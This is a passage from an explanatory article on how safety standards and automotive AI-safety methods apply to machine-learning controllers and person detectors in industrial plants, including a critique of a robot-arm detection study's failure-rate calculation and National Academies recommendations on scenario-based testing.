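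The Yokkaichi column has a similar structure, with rule-based limits and operators who can take over. In the example reactor, the backup could be the old PID loops, and the limiting logic could stop the network from closing the coolant valve completely. But this logic would not have caught the failure after six weeks of impure feed, because each valve position was acceptable in itself and the problem was that the network opened the valve too slowly. To catch that, a supervisor would have to predict what the tank was about to do, which again requires an accurate model.

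A second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements. In April 2026, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al.) called it the most promising upcoming standard but said it was still under development and developers could not use it yet. Kurzidem and colleagues were well placed to know this because they work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, which belongs to the group writing the standard.

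For a process plant, the answer also depends on whether the AI is inside the shutdown system. Outside it, a learned controller counts as ordinary control under IEC 61511, with the limit on claimed reliability described earlier. Putting AI inside the shutdown system is much harder, and Lundteigen, who helps maintain IEC 61511, expects it only in rare cases. It would add stages that she says existing functional-safety standards do not cover, such as preparing data, training, watching for changes in the input data and deciding when to retrain. She thinks AI would be easier to use in the paperwork around a shutdown system, for example to find conflicting assumptions in hazard studies.

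Myklebust suggests filling such gaps with a safety case, which can include evidence on matters that no standard covers. The UN driving rules take the same approach. The presentation also cites the EU's AI Act, which lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk. If its controller counts as a safety component, a waterworks might therefore face legal duties that a chemical plant with the same kind of controller does not.

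### A car standard on the factory floor

Kurzidem and colleagues provide the clearest example of automotive methods applied to an industrial system. Their system watches the area around a robot arm and stops the arm when a person comes near. It must ignore driverless transport vehicles, which may pass while the arm keeps working. The team built the system in a laboratory laid out like a production hall and has not put it into service in a factory.

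They followed ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It sets out a cycle in which developers write safety requirements, collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and correct its weaknesses. Developers repeat the cycle until they have enough evidence for a safety argument, and continue to monitor the system after release. The method allows for an incomplete first specification, which suits a problem such as defining what a person looks like.

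The researchers also took the structure of their ODD from PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving. The scenery category became the layout of the hall, the environment category became dust, light and temperature, and the dynamic elements became people, vehicles and carried objects. One entry limits walking speed to 1.6 metres a second. They recommend keeping a library of triggering conditions, and their own fell into three main groups: people hidden behind objects, people in unusual poses, and people in clothing that changes their outline. To compensate, they used three cameras and added conventional motion detection alongside the AI.

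The test results show how easily a safety calculation can go wrong. In 2,520 images containing 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. The images were deliberately difficult, so this is not the rate to expect on an ordinary day. The target was fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. The researchers proposed combining nine consecutive images, because

$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004$$

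which is below the target if the misses are independent. They acknowledge that this condition fails when the detector has a systematic weakness. Someone who crouches to tie a shoe will look much the same in all nine images. If the detector always missed 1% of poses, the chance of missing a person could not fall below 1%, however many images the system combined.

A second problem, which they do not discuss, is that the result is a probability for each group of nine images, while the target is a rate per hour. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and someone is in view for a full hour. That gives 4,000 groups, so even if misses were independent, the system would miss the person in about 0.016 groups an hour, roughly 1,600 times the target. Not every such miss would hurt anyone, but the two numbers can't be compared directly. Under the same assumptions, the system would need groups of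 15 images to meet the target.

A plant would make the first of these mistakes if it treated successive sensor readings as independent, as in the earlier example of the coated jacket wall.

The project applied the first half of the automotive method by defining an ODD, searching for triggering conditions and testing known weaknesses. The researchers note that an ODD can provide the basis for coverage figures, but they do not report any or estimate the risk from unknown scenarios. The study did not cover monitoring in service. The project took its safety target from machinery standards because the automotive documents had none that would apply to a robot arm.

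It is also a test of perception, so driving methods transfer to it more easily than they would to a reactor. A person can look at each image and say whether the detector was right. To judge a coolant valve's position, they would need to know what the tank did over the next half hour, which has to come from the simulator or the plant. Kurzidem and colleagues say that industrial automation still has no standard form of ODD, partly because its uses vary so much. They suggest that language models could help draft one from existing standards and experts' knowledge.

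### The National Academies' case for scenarios

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports using part of the method outside driving. Its chapter on engineering calls scenario-driven development promising. Developers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, then decide how much training data the system needs for each one and how accurate it must be. Ordinary training aims for a low average error, which allows a model to do badly in rare situations. Separate targets for each scenario prevent that, at least for the rare situations in the catalogue.

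For the example reactor, engineers might accept a few degrees of error after a small feed change but almost none after a loss of cooling. The National Academies' recommendation is general, and they do not report a trial of it in a process plant. They also call the catalogue exhaustive, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of systems that keep encountering new situations after release.

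They are more cautious about detecting those new things. Developers can hold back some unusual cases and test whether the system flags them, but the result applies only if future surprises resemble those cases, which nobody can check before the system is in use. The "unknown field" warning in the ENEOS project has this weakness. Engineers could test it with unusually fast feed or warm water, but not with an impurity that had never appeared in their records.

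The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, and warn that neural-network controllers trained by reinforcement learning can become unstable. Four years of operation at Yokkaichi do not contradict this, because the plant relied on the controller for steady production and low steam use, and kept other equipment to protect the column when control failed.

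One of their proposals, which a plant could adopt at little cost, is that a separate team write its own requirements for the test data. They suggest that close agreement between independent teams is a sign that the requirements are sound. For the reactor, two teams could each write an ODD and a list of upsets. If only one team included deposits on the jacket wall, the owner would find a gap before running any simulations. But two teams with the same training and the same plant records could agree because both had overlooked the impurity.
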